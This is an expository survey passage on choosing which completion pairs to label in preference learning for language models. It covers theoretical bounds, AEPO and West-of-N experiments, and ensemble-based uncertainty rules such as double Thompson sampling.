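D-optimal design is meant to estimate all the weights precisely, even when the developer only needs to know which completion is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. They consider a fixed list of pairs, one per prompt, and try to identify the preferred completion in every pair. A pair needs no more labels once the confidence interval for its gap lies entirely above zero, even if that interval is wide, while a pair with a narrower interval that includes zero still needs more.

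Their simpler algorithm labels the pair with the largest *remaining uncertainty*, which is half the width of the pair's interval minus the size of its estimated gap. They compare it with a rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval. In their example with $m$ pairs, one pair has a gap of $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1, and labeling one pair gives no information about any other. The widest-interval rule needs a number of labels proportional to $m/\epsilon^2$, because it gives the easy pairs as many labels as the hard one. The remaining-uncertainty rule needs a number proportional to $m + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200. The proof leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the true ratio could be quite different from 50.

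Zhao and Jun's main theorem covers a more elaborate algorithm, which works in rounds and drops pairs once their order is clear. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where the developer chooses $\delta$, the algorithm orders every pair correctly and stops after a number of labels whose leading term is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\, \max_{i}\, \frac{d_i^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} d_i}{(\theta^\top d_i)^2}$$

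Here $\lambda$ gives the share of labels that each pair receives, and $H(\lambda)$ is the average information per label under $\lambda$. The numerator is proportional to the variance of a pair's estimated gap, and the denominator is the square of its true gap. The hardest pair is the one with the largest ratio, where the estimate is noisiest relative to the gap. The best division of labels makes this largest ratio as small as possible.

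Zhao and Jun call this guarantee *instance-dependent* because it depends on the gaps and features of the particular list. Earlier guarantees were worst-case bounds, which are the same for easy and hard lists with the same number of features. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any algorithm with this reliability needs. Apart from constants and logarithms, the leading term of their guarantee is at most about 1.2 times the lower bound if no gap exceeds 2, and seven times if the largest gap is 4.

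The theorem requires that the true score is linear in known features, that labels are independent, and that no pair is an exact tie. The developer must also know a lower limit on $p(1-p)$ across the list. The algorithm may request many labels on the same pair. After the main rounds, it requests one new label for each label it requested earlier, on the same pair. The final model uses only these new labels, because the confidence bound is invalid when earlier answers influenced which pairs to label.

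The constants are also very large. With 100 features, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives more than 100 million labels, so a developer couldn't use the theorem to set a budget. The theorem is still useful for understanding which pairs need labels, and the remaining-uncertainty rule is its practical version.

Ordering every pair correctly also means using most of the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps, where mistakes matter least. A policy that misorders two completions 0.1 points apart loses at most 0.1 points.

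### Regret and the best completion

Another branch of theory measures how much score a learner loses rather than how many pairs it misorders. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In a *contextual dueling bandit*, it chooses two options for a given context and sees only which one wins. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the options are completions.

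Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, also let the learner choose the prompt. They want a final policy with a small *suboptimality gap*, which is the largest difference, across prompts, between the best completion's score and the score of the policy's completion.

The AE-Borda algorithm estimates the chance that each completion would beat a random completion to the same prompt, with upper and lower confidence bounds. It selects the prompt on which the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound are furthest apart, since the value of the best completion is least certain there. It then compares the completion with the highest upper bound to a random one. After $T$ labels, the final policy picks, for each prompt, the completion whose lower bound was highest in any round.

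If the score is linear in $m$ features, the suboptimality gap after $T$ labels shrinks at least as fast as $m \log T / \sqrt{T}$, up to a constant. Halving this bound takes more than four times as many labels. The proof assumes that a completion's score and its chance of beating a random completion both vary smoothly, within a known limit.

Mehta and colleagues explain why the algorithm doesn't carry over directly to language models. Most random strings of tokens are gibberish, so any sensible completion would beat them and $p(1-p)$ would be close to zero. Labelling one pair at a time would also make training very inefficient, and uncertainty is harder to estimate for a large network. Their version for language models therefore still seeks uncertain prompts but doesn't have the guarantee.

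The goal affects which comparisons are worth labelling. Suppose a prompt has four completions, with true scores of 3, 2.8, 0 and −0.2. A developer who wants the best completion can ignore the two bad ones after a few labels and concentrate on the top two. Learning the whole reward function requires accurate estimates of all the differences in score, including the one between the two bad completions. Zhao and Jun criticise the suboptimality gap because it is zero for any reward model that finds the best completion, even one that misorders the rest.

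*Cumulative regret* adds up the policy's shortfall over every round of learning. A learner that minimises it soon stops generating bad completions, even if comparing them would be informative. Minimising cumulative regret makes sense for a product whose users provide the labels as they use it. A developer who pays labellers before release loses nothing when the labellers read bad completions, and should care only about the quality of the final policy.

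Many algorithms that aim for low regret are *optimistic*, meaning that they favour completions whose scores might be high. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimism can fail if the learner compares the wrong completions. In the paper's first example, one completion has a score of 1 and two others have a score of 0. An existing algorithm's estimates of how the two bad completions compare with the good one are uncertain, so it generates both bad completions and has the labeller compare them with each other. These labels leave the uncertainty about the good completion unchanged. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy remains at least half a point below the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ shrinks. That number is about 11,000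 when the maximum score is 1 and $\beta = 0.1$.

Comparing each new completion with one from the reference policy doesn't always solve this problem. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference policy nearly always generates a very bad completion, so the new one nearly always wins and the comparisons don't show which of two good completions is better. They instead compare a completion from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, which improves as training continues. They prove that regret under this scheme grows in proportion to $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ after $T$ rounds, or about $T^{0.52}$ when $\beta = 0.1$, so the average regret per round tends towards zero. The proof covers only a finite list of completions to a single prompt, so it doesn't address generalisation from one prompt to another.

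### Choosing pairs for the policy's objective

The developer ultimately wants a good policy, and some errors in the reward model affect the policy more than others. D-optimal design ignores this difference. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights the uncertainty in each direction by how much an error in that direction would change the policy. Han and colleagues' design criterion has the same aim.

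For example, suppose each label gives information about one of two features, and an error in the first adds nine times as much to the policy's loss as an equal error in the second. D-optimal design would divide 100 labels evenly, for an expected loss proportional to 9/50 + 1/50, or 0.20. A 75 to 25 split minimizes the loss, reducing it to 9/75 + 1/25, or 0.16. D-optimal design would need 125 labels to match that.

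*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same objective but changes how the policy generates the pairs. It shows that when pairs are drawn in the usual way, DPO doesn't move the policy in the direction that would improve it fastest. For each pair, the ideal update is proportional to the true score gap minus the policy's implicit gap, but DPO's update is proportional to the difference between the probabilities those gaps imply. If the true gap is 1 and the implicit gap is −1, the gaps differ by 2 and the probabilities by 0.46. If the true gap is 4 and the implicit gap is 2, the gaps again differ by 2, but the probabilities differ by only 0.10. DPO therefore responds too weakly to errors on pairs with wide gaps.

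PILAF compensates by generating such pairs more often. For some prompts, it draws both completions from the current policy. For the rest, it draws one from a version of the policy shifted towards completions with high implicit scores and the other from a version shifted towards low ones. In the exact form of the method, the two kinds of draw together multiply each pair's ordinary sampling probability by a factor proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is computed from the implicit gap. Relative to a tie, this makes a pair with an implicit gap of 2 about 2.4 times as frequent as under ordinary sampling, and a pair with a gap of 4 about 14 times as frequent.

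This is compatible with the finding that lopsided pairs carry less information, and Feng and colleagues derive the same two conditions for an informative pair: similar scores and a large difference in features. The Fisher formula gives the value of a single label, whereas PILAF balances the whole collection of labels. Once the extra frequency cancels $p(1-p)$, the total information depends only on how much the features vary among the policy's completions. Errors affect the policy most in the directions where the features vary most, so PILAF makes the estimates most precise there.

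Feng and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall then falls in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of labels. This is faster than the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate of Mehta and colleagues because the objective is nearly flat around the best policy, so halving the error in the weights cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. Feng and colleagues describe their method as optimal, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't rule out a better scheme.

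The practical version uses the shifted policies for half of the prompts and applies the shift token by token. It takes 1.5 times as much computation per pair as ordinary sampling.

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-8B as the labeller. When they collected all the pairs before a training pass, the policy's final objective was −12.30 with PILAF, −13.68 with random pairs, and −13.37 when they generated eight completions and labelled the two with the highest and lowest implicit scores. When they collected new pairs at every training step, the figures were −6.42, −7.11 and −6.77 respectively.

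In the first setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. If the developer bought labels only as training used them, PILAF's label efficiency would be about 1.7. But the same reward model gave the labels and scored the trained policies, so the test can't show whether people would have preferred the results.

### How much a larger pool can offer

The widest quality gap between two completions that a selection rule can choose depends on the size of the pool. If the quality of completions to a prompt is normally distributed, statisticians can calculate the expected gap between the best and worst of $N$ completions.

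| Completions (N) | Expected gap, best to worst | Multiple of the gap for N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 standard deviations | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 4.4 |

Each of the first few extra completions adds more than later ones do. Going from two completions per prompt to four adds 0.93 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 100 adds 1.49 but requires 84 more completions.

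These gaps are upper limits, because reaching them requires knowing the true quality of every completion in advance. In practice, a rule must use predicted scores. If predicted and true scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the expected true gap between the completions with the highest and lowest predictions is half the upper limit. With 100 completions, that is 2.5 standard deviations, about the same as the expected gap between the best and worst of six completions whose true scores are known. A better predictor can therefore increase the gap more than a much larger pool can.

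A wide gap isn't always what the developer needs, either. If one standard deviation equals one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, the best and worst of 100 completions are about five points apart, and people would prefer the best one more than 99% of the time. A human label on that pair adds almost nothing to the prediction, though the pair might still be useful in DPO as an example of what to generate and what to avoid. With only six completions, the expected gap between best and worst already exceeds 2.4, the most informative value in the single-feature case. Larger pools help a reward model mainly by offering a wider choice of dissimilar completions with moderate gaps.

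The normal distribution is an assumption. If completions to an arithmetic problem are either right or wrong, the gap can't exceed the difference between a right and a wrong answer, however many completions the model generates. A larger pool is only more likely to contain both.

### Where labelling departs from the theory

The theorems assume that the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly. When it can't, training on random pairs still gives the best fit to the kind of pairs the developer samples, while training on selected pairs gives the best fit to an unusual subset and may fit all other pairs worse.

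Du and colleagues analyse a related problem with language models as labellers. Suppose an AI labeller overrates bulleted lists in answers about programming and underrates them equally in answers about cooking. Over random pairs, the two errors could cancel. If a selection rule rates programming pairs as more informative and chooses mostly those, the reward model learns to overrate bulleted lists. Checking the labeller against human judgements on random pairs beforehand wouldn't prevent this, because the selection itself stops the errors from cancelling.

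To solve this, they estimate the labeller's bias together with the human preferences, using some trusted human labels. They then choose pairs by how much information they give about human preferences after allowing for the bias. They tested this with 17 AI labellers on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. By a proxy estimate, the resulting policy's average shortfall was 29.1% lower than with an otherwise identical design that ignored the bias. They also show that their design can do worse than the one that ignores the bias if the bias is poorly estimated.

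The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that noise depends only on the score gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that multiply the gap by a reliability factor for each labeller, and notes that a labeller's reliability may vary with the kind of prompt. Under such a model, a tie labelled by someone with half the normal reliability provides a quarter of the information, so the developer would need four times as many labels to learn as much. If people become careless when two answers seem equally good, near ties provide less information than the formula implies.

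Finally, the theorems assume that all labels cost the same. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by dividing a budget between cheap preference labels and more expensive correct answers. But it still gives every preference label the same price, and it aims to estimate a statistical quantity rather than train a policy.

The pairs that a rule selects may well be slower to label. For equal feature differences, a tie has 2.4 times the information of a pair with a score gap of 2. If the tie takes a labeller more than 2.4 times as long to decide, the more obvious pair provides more information per dollar. Average labelling times differ about sevenfold between tasks, so a 2.4-fold difference between pairs is plausible. A rule that maximised information per minute would need to predict each pair's labelling time as well as its score gap.

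## Experiments that choose pairs by the text alone

Most selection rules from statistical theory need a reward model, either to predict scores or to supply the features on which two completions differ. A developer without any labels has no such model, but can still compare the completions as texts. Jinnai and Honda proposed a method for this in 2024, Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO). The published version, *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (Jinnai and Honda, 2025), adds two baselines and a test on Japanese moral judgements.

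### How AEPO scores a pair

A sentence-embedding model turns each completion into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are, and identical texts have a similarity of 1. From a pool of $N$ completions, AEPO picks the pair with the highest value of

$$t(y_1) + t(y_2) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y_1, y_2), \qquad t(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \neq y} \mathrm{sim}(y, y')$$

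Here $t(y)$ is the typicality of completion $y$, its average similarity to the rest of the pool. Jinnai and Honda call this representativeness. The last term penalises pairs whose completions resemble each other, and the developer sets its weight $\lambda$. Jinnai and Honda write the rule with distances (one minus the similarity), which shifts every pair's score by the same amount, so the rule still picks the same pair.

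Suppose a pool has four completions, A, B, C and D, with similarities AB 0.9, AC 0.5, AD 0.2, BC 0.4, BD 0.1 and CD 0.1. The typicality of A is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2)/4, or 0.40. The typicality of B is 0.35, of C 0.25 and of D 0.10.

| Pair | Sum of typicalities (score at λ = 0) | Similarity of the two | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.75 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| A, C | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| A, D | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
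| B, C | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| B, D | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| C, D | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

As λ increases from 0 to 1, the rule first picks the near-duplicates A and B, then A and C once λ passes 0.25, and B and D once it passes 0.5.

Near-duplicates are a problem at λ = 0. For a prompt that asked for a paraphrase of a sentence about cold weather, the rule chose two completions with exactly the same words, so the label was wasted. Too much weight on diversity can instead favour bad completions. In the example, D is the least typical completion in the pool, and it may be unlike the others because it is bad. Another prompt asked for two sentences meaning that someone went to the store. With λ = 1, one of the two chosen completions was a list of five sentences, most of which meant something else. A labeller would predictably reject it, so the label would add little information.

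### Why a typical completion might be a good one

Jinnai and Honda give two reasons for their formula. First, similar texts tend to have similar quality, so from a label on a completion close to many others, the developer also learns something about those others. Second, if the two labelled completions are nearly alike, a third is about equally close to both, so the label doesn't help the developer judge the third's quality. They present both reasons as heuristics and prove no guarantee.

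The typicality term comes from *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a way of generating text in which a model produces many outputs and the developer keeps the one most similar to the rest. It works well for translation, summarisation and image captioning, plausibly because good outputs have more in common with each other than wrong ones do. Jinnai and Honda also found that the completions AEPO selected had higher average reward-model scores than randomly chosen ones.

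Typicality stops being a sign of quality when a model usually makes the same mistake. If 70 of 100 completions give the same wrong date, the most typical completions will be wrong. In one of Jinnai and Honda's Japanese examples, the prompt asked whether it is wrong to drink your own coffee in a café, which the people who labelled the dataset had judged to be wrong. With λ = 0.5, AEPO selected two completions that said it was not wrong, so preferring either one could not teach the model the right answer. In creative writing, too, the most typical poem is probably not the best.

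The diversity term has a similar weakness. Two medical answers may share almost every word and differ only in whether they call a dose safe. An embedding model may treat them as near-duplicates, even though a comparison between them would be very useful.

### The two versions of West-of-N

Jinnai and Honda mainly compare AEPO with West-of-N, which pairs the best and worst of N completions. In their version, the labeller judges all N completions to find that pair, so West-of-N covers only 2/N as many prompts as AEPO on the same labelling budget.

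The method they cite uses labels differently. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on existing labels and used it to pick the best and worst of 64 new completions. They added this pair to the training data with the model's ranking as its label, so nobody had to label the new completions. The method chooses pairs with wide quality gaps because the model is least likely to get their order wrong. Pace and colleagues prove that if the model's predicted preference probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, it orders the chosen pair correctly with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ when the pool is very large. For errors of up to 0.1, that probability is at least 80%.

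They tested this on three preference datasets by training on half of each and generating new pairs for the prompts in the other half. Two of the datasets had human labels, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for helpful and harmless dialogue. The generated pairs improved the reward model about as much as, or more than, the other half of the labels did. Accuracy on held-out human preferences rose by up to about 2.3 percentage points, whereas earlier work found that doubling the data added about one point. If a developer can reach the same result with half the human labels, the label efficiency is about two.

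But this baseline is an existing set of pairs, while the new pairs came from the policy that the reward model would later score, so some of the benefit may come from more relevant completions. The gains were also larger when the starting reward model was better, so the method helps least when a developer has very few labels. It is an alternative to buying more labels, whereas AEPO is a way to choose which pairs people label.

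### More prompts or more completions per prompt

Labelling the whole pool is worthwhile only if the extra judgements on each prompt help more than labelling additional prompts would. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off directly in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They took prompts with two completions each from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, then added two more completions per prompt from other language models. One reward model ranked all the completions, and another scored the trained policies.

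The experiments kept the total number of ranked completions fixed and varied how many belonged to each prompt. The scores below are for two small language models trained to prefer each completion to all those ranked below it.

| Prompts | Completions per prompt | Pairwise comparisons in the rankings | Score, OPT-1.3B | Score, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
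| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 55.3 | 57.5 |

In every setting that Song and colleagues tried, four completions on half the prompts beat two on all of them, though three completions did slightly worse than two in a couple of cases. They report that GPT-4 gave the same order when it compared the trained LLaMA models' answers. For OPT-1.3B, halving the prompts while keeping two completions each lowered the score by 1.0, but going from two completions to four on the remaining prompts raised it by 2.5. With an eighth of the data, halving the prompts lowered the score by 2.5 and the extra completions raised it by 4.6.

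The budget in this experiment counts completions, so a ranking of four uses twice as much of it as a comparison of two. If the developer paid for each pairwise comparison, the last row of the table could cost up to three times as much as the first. The result is therefore strongest for a labeller that rates completions one at a time, such as a reward model.

Better training text also explains part of the gain. Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to imitate only the top-ranked completion. OPT-1.3B's score still rose from 52.6 to 55.1. The best of four completions is usually better than the best of two, so the policy had better examples to imitate.

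### AEPO against random pairs

Jinnai and Honda ran their main test on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing methods that learn from feedback. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences, generated up to 128 completions per prompt. The OASST reward model labelled the selected completions. Jinnai and Honda then trained the same Mistral model on the labelled pairs with DPO.

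Two other reward models, Eurus and PairRM, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Prompts used | Labels, relative to random pairs | Win rate, Eurus | Win rate, PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | All | 1 | 57.1% | 55.5% |
| AEPO, λ = 0 | All | 1 | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | All | 1 | 60.3% | 56.4% |
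| AEPO, λ = 1 | All | 1 | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| AEPO, λ = 2 | All | 1 | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| West-of-N, N = 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 58.2% | 56.6% |
| West-of-N, N = 8 | 1/4 | 1 | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| West-of-N, N = 128 | 1/64 | 1 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| West-of-N, N = 128 | All | 64 | 67.3% | 64.2% |

AEPO with λ = 1 beat random pairs by about three points measured with Eurus and 1.4 measured with PairRM. The Eurus gain is modest, but it is several times the spread between training runs, so it probably isn't a fluke of one run. With λ = 0, which removes the diversity term, AEPO did worse than random pairs, so typicality alone can't explain the improvement.

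With the same labelling budget, West-of-N did slightly better than random pairs when it used four completions on each of half the prompts, as the results of Song and colleagues would suggest. It did much worse with 128 completions per prompt, which left enough budget for only one prompt in 64. Quite small pools gave most of the benefit of labelling every completion. With eight completions on every prompt, which takes four times as many labels as random pairs, the win rate was already 67.2% in a single run.

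Jinnai and Honda count one label for each completion judged. If people compare completions in pairs instead, a random or AEPO pair needs one comparison, but finding both the best and the worst of eight completions takes ten, even if the labeller never makes a mistake. Labelling the whole pool to get the 67.2% would then take ten times as many labels as AEPO, rather than four times as many.

Two other rules that look only at the text beat random pairs by less than one point, as scored by Eurus. The first, Coreset, picks two completions so that no other completion in the pool is far from both, and reached 57.7%. The second picks the completions with the highest and lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the language model, and reached 57.9%. Selecting by text alone doesn't guarantee a clear gain, and AEPO's balance of typicality and diversity seems to matter.

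### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The results were less regular on the dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Jinnai and Honda trained on 5,000 prompts from each half of the dataset and tested on 1,000 from each, again with OASST as the labeller.

| Method | Helpfulness, Eurus | Helpfulness, PairRM | Harmlessness, Eurus | Harmlessness, PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 61.5% | 60.7% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
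| West-of-N, N = 4, equal budget | 62.1% | 59.7% | 69.4% | 67.7% |
| West-of-N, N = 8, equal budget | 63.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | 68.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 62.1% | 59.5% | 71.6% | 68.8% |
| AEPO, λ = 2 | 63.8% | 59.5% | 77.7% | 67.9% |
| West-of-N, N = 128, 64 times the labels | 65.3% | 61.4% | 72.5% | 68.3% |

When scored by Eurus, AEPO with λ = 0.5 beat random pairs by almost 12 points on harmlessness, and it also beat West-of-N, which used 64 times as many labels. When scored by PairRM, the gain over random pairs was only 2.2 points. With λ = 2, the gain was nine points under Eurus and less than half a point under PairRM. A developer who used only PairRM would conclude that AEPO makes little difference on this dataset.

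The results also depend on λ in a way that is hard to explain. Jinnai and Honda consider λ = 1 a good choice throughout their experiments, but here it did worse than both 0.5 and 2 by Eurus's scores. On helpfulness, λ = 1 beat random pairs by only 0.6 points by Eurus's scores and lost to them by 1.2 by PairRM's. West-of-N with eight completions beat it on both measures at the same budget. A developer can't tell in advance which λ will work best, so the 68.0% and 80.1% overstate the results a developer should expect. Choosing λ on one dataset and testing it on another would give a fairer estimate. Carrying λ = 1 over from AlpacaFarm gives gains of 0.6 and 3.3 points by Eurus's scores.

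Surprisingly, labelling all 128 completions did worse than labelling two. Jinnai and Honda suspect *overoptimisation*, in which the highest-scoring completion exploits an error in the reward model instead of being good. This is more likely in a larger pool. But overoptimisation usually produces a policy that the labelling model rates highly, and the fully labelled data led to lower win rates than AEPO with λ = 0.5 even according to OASST, the labelling model. Another possibility is that the best and worst of 128 completions were too easy to tell apart to make good training pairs. Fuller labelling helped much less here than on AlpacaFarm, where it helped a great deal.

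### Other settings and the cost of selection

Jinnai and Honda trained their models with *LoRA*, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In single runs on AlpacaFarm with twice as many added weights, AEPO's win rate according to Eurus was 63.6% with λ = 1, compared with 59.3% for random pairs. West-of-N with four completions reached 63.7% at the same budget, so AEPO still beat random pairs but no longer beat West-of-N. The larger LoRA also raised the win rate of random pairs by about two points without additional labels, so the gain from selection is comparable to the gain from an ordinary training choice.

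The similarity measure seems to matter less. AEPO beat random pairs whether it used the sentence-embedding model, a learned measure of translation quality, or BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases. It also helped when Jinnai and Honda used Mistral's completions to train Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model, though the gain was only two points (54.0% against 52.0%). The Dolly result matters to developers who want to label a dataset once and train several models on it.

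The Japanese test comes closest to using human labels. People had judged whether each of 800 short statements described something morally wrong. A Japanese language model wrote assessments of the statements, and Gemma 2, a language model from Google, rated the selected assessments by how well they matched the human judgements. A larger version of Gemma 2 evaluated the trained models, and AEPO did better overall than random pairs and West-of-N. However, no person compared two completions in any of Jinnai and Honda's experiments, a limitation they acknowledge.

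Selection needs little computation. Choosing pairs from pools of 128 completions for all three datasets took about 49 hours on a small graphics processor. At $0.67 per label and $0.00026 per completion, each selected label would have to be worth about 1.05 random labels to cover the cost of generating a pool that size. AEPO may well exceed that, but Jinnai and Honda didn't train on random pairs at larger budgets, so their results don't show how many random labels would match its three-point gain.

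A reward model can provide information that the text alone can't, such as whether two very different completions are about equally good. The D-optimal rule of Shen and colleagues, for example, gives less weight to pairs with a predictable winner. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) selects data by the quality of the completions and how much that quality varies, using scores from a language model, a reward model or a comparison with reference answers. Such rules can avoid labeling an obviously bad outlier if the scores are accurate enough.

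## Experiments that choose pairs by the reward model's uncertainty

Choosing pairs by epistemic uncertainty requires a reward model that provides an estimate of it. An ordinary reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, outputs a single score with no measure of its uncertainty (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026).

### Many heads on one network

The usual remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of models that start from different random weights and learn from the same labels. Training dozens of complete language models would take a lot of compute, so the models usually share most of the network. One language model turns the prompt and completion into a vector, and many small networks, called *heads*, each turn that vector into a score. Dwaracherla and colleagues call such a model an *epistemic neural network*.

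All the heads learn to predict the same labels, so they give similar scores to completions like the labelled ones. On unfamiliar completions, their scores still differ because they started with different weights. To stop training from erasing those differences, Dwaracherla and colleagues add a penalty to each head's loss that grows as its weights move away from their starting values. They weaken this penalty as labels accumulate, so the labels gradually affect the scores more than the random starting weights do.

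Here is how four heads might predict the labels on two pairs. Each number is the probability that a person prefers the first completion.

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jokes | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Two answers about tax law | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The mean is 0.50 for both pairs, so a model with a single score could not distinguish them. The heads all predict that people are split on the jokes, so another label would add almost no information. On the tax answers, two heads predict that people will prefer the first completion and two predict the opposite, so at least two heads are wrong.

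If the developer treats the four heads as equally plausible and a labeller prefers the first tax answer, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards heads 1 and 3. The predicted probability that the next label on that pair also favours the first answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The same result on the jokes would raise the joke pair's probability only to 0.5005.

This also suggests a way to test whether the heads' disagreement carries information about what the model has yet to learn. An ensemble should predict that two independent labels on the tax answers will match 75% of the time, because whichever head is right, most labelers would prefer the same answer. A single-score model that predicts 0.50 would predict a match half the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared their ensemble with a single head after 40,000 labels. The two predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was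 much better at predicting several related labels together, so its disagreement did carry this information.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the underlying language model's size and starting weights mattered most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, and the comparison suggests that a network already trained to score completions would have worked better. An ensemble whose heads share one network can also miss important differences between completions. If the network gives nearly the same vector to two medical answers that differ only in whether a dose is safe, every head will score them alike and the ensemble will show almost no uncertainty.

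### Three selection rules

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three rules for choosing two completions from a pool. Their paper is the origin of this line of experiments.

*Boltzmann exploration* needs only one score, $r(x,y)$, per completion. It draws two different completions at random, with the chance of drawing completion $y$ proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a *temperature* the developer sets. At a very high temperature, it picks pairs almost uniformly at random. At a temperature near zero, it nearly always picks the two completions with the highest scores.

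*Infomax* looks for the pair on which the heads disagree most. For each pair, it computes every head's predicted probability $p_k = \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$ and then picks the pair with the greatest variance,

$$V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \bar p)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of predictions and $\bar p$ is their mean. Infomax measures disagreement about the label rather than about the scores. If one head predicts a gap of 4 and another a gap of 6, their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998, and the rule ignores the pair because both heads expect the same answer. When the heads differ only a little, the variance is roughly $[\bar p(1-\bar p)]^2$ times the variance of the predicted gap. A D-optimal rule multiplies the same variance by $p(1-p)$ without squaring it, so infomax avoids pairs with a predictable winner even more strongly.

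*Double Thompson sampling* looks for two completions that might each be the best in the pool. It draws a head at random and takes the completion which that head scores highest, then draws another head and does the same. If both heads score the same completion highest, it keeps drawing heads until it gets a different completion. After 30 failed attempts, it takes the second completion at random.

The following scores, from an ensemble with only two heads, show how the rules differ.

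| Completion | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.85 |
| Q | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.85 |
| R | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| S | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Infomax picks R and S because the heads' probabilities for that pair are 0.88 and 0.12, compared with 0.60 and 0.40 for P and Q. But both heads score R and S below P and Q, so a label on R and S would not help find the best completion. Double Thompson sampling picks P and Q, the top-scoring completions from the two heads. If Boltzmann exploration uses the average scores, it has an 85% chance of picking P and Q at a temperature of 1.

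Double Thompson sampling has an advantage over Boltzmann exploration when a completion looks mediocre on average but might be excellent. Suppose nine of ten heads score completion P highest and T poorly, while the tenth scores T highest by a wide margin. Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature would pass over T. Double Thompson sampling would choose P and T for labelling about 96% of the time, because 30 further draws are very likely to include the tenth head.

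### The 2024 experiment

Dwaracherla and colleagues used these rules in their loop, with 32 prompts per round and 100 completions per prompt. They kept Gemini Nano frozen and trained ten heads on top of it, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. The prompts came from a dataset of requests for help.

Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated labeller, built on Gemini Pro, is noisy. It correctly predicted people's choices on 75.5% of held-out helpfulness pairs, and two of its labels for the same pair matched only about 62% of the time. They compare this to sending every pair to a different person. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another more often, about 73% of the time, though on different prompts.

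The experiment trained only reward models, not the language model. To test each reward model, Gemini Nano generated 100 completions for each of 2,048 new prompts, and the completion that the reward model scored highest was compared with a single ordinary completion. The win rate was the simulated labeller's average probability of preferring the chosen completion, over five runs with different random seeds.

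Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate. With about 3,000 labels, it matched the result that random pairs reached with 30,000, so its label efficiency at that level was about ten. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that used only one score per completion. It worked best at low temperatures, and always including the top-scoring completion did not improve it. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

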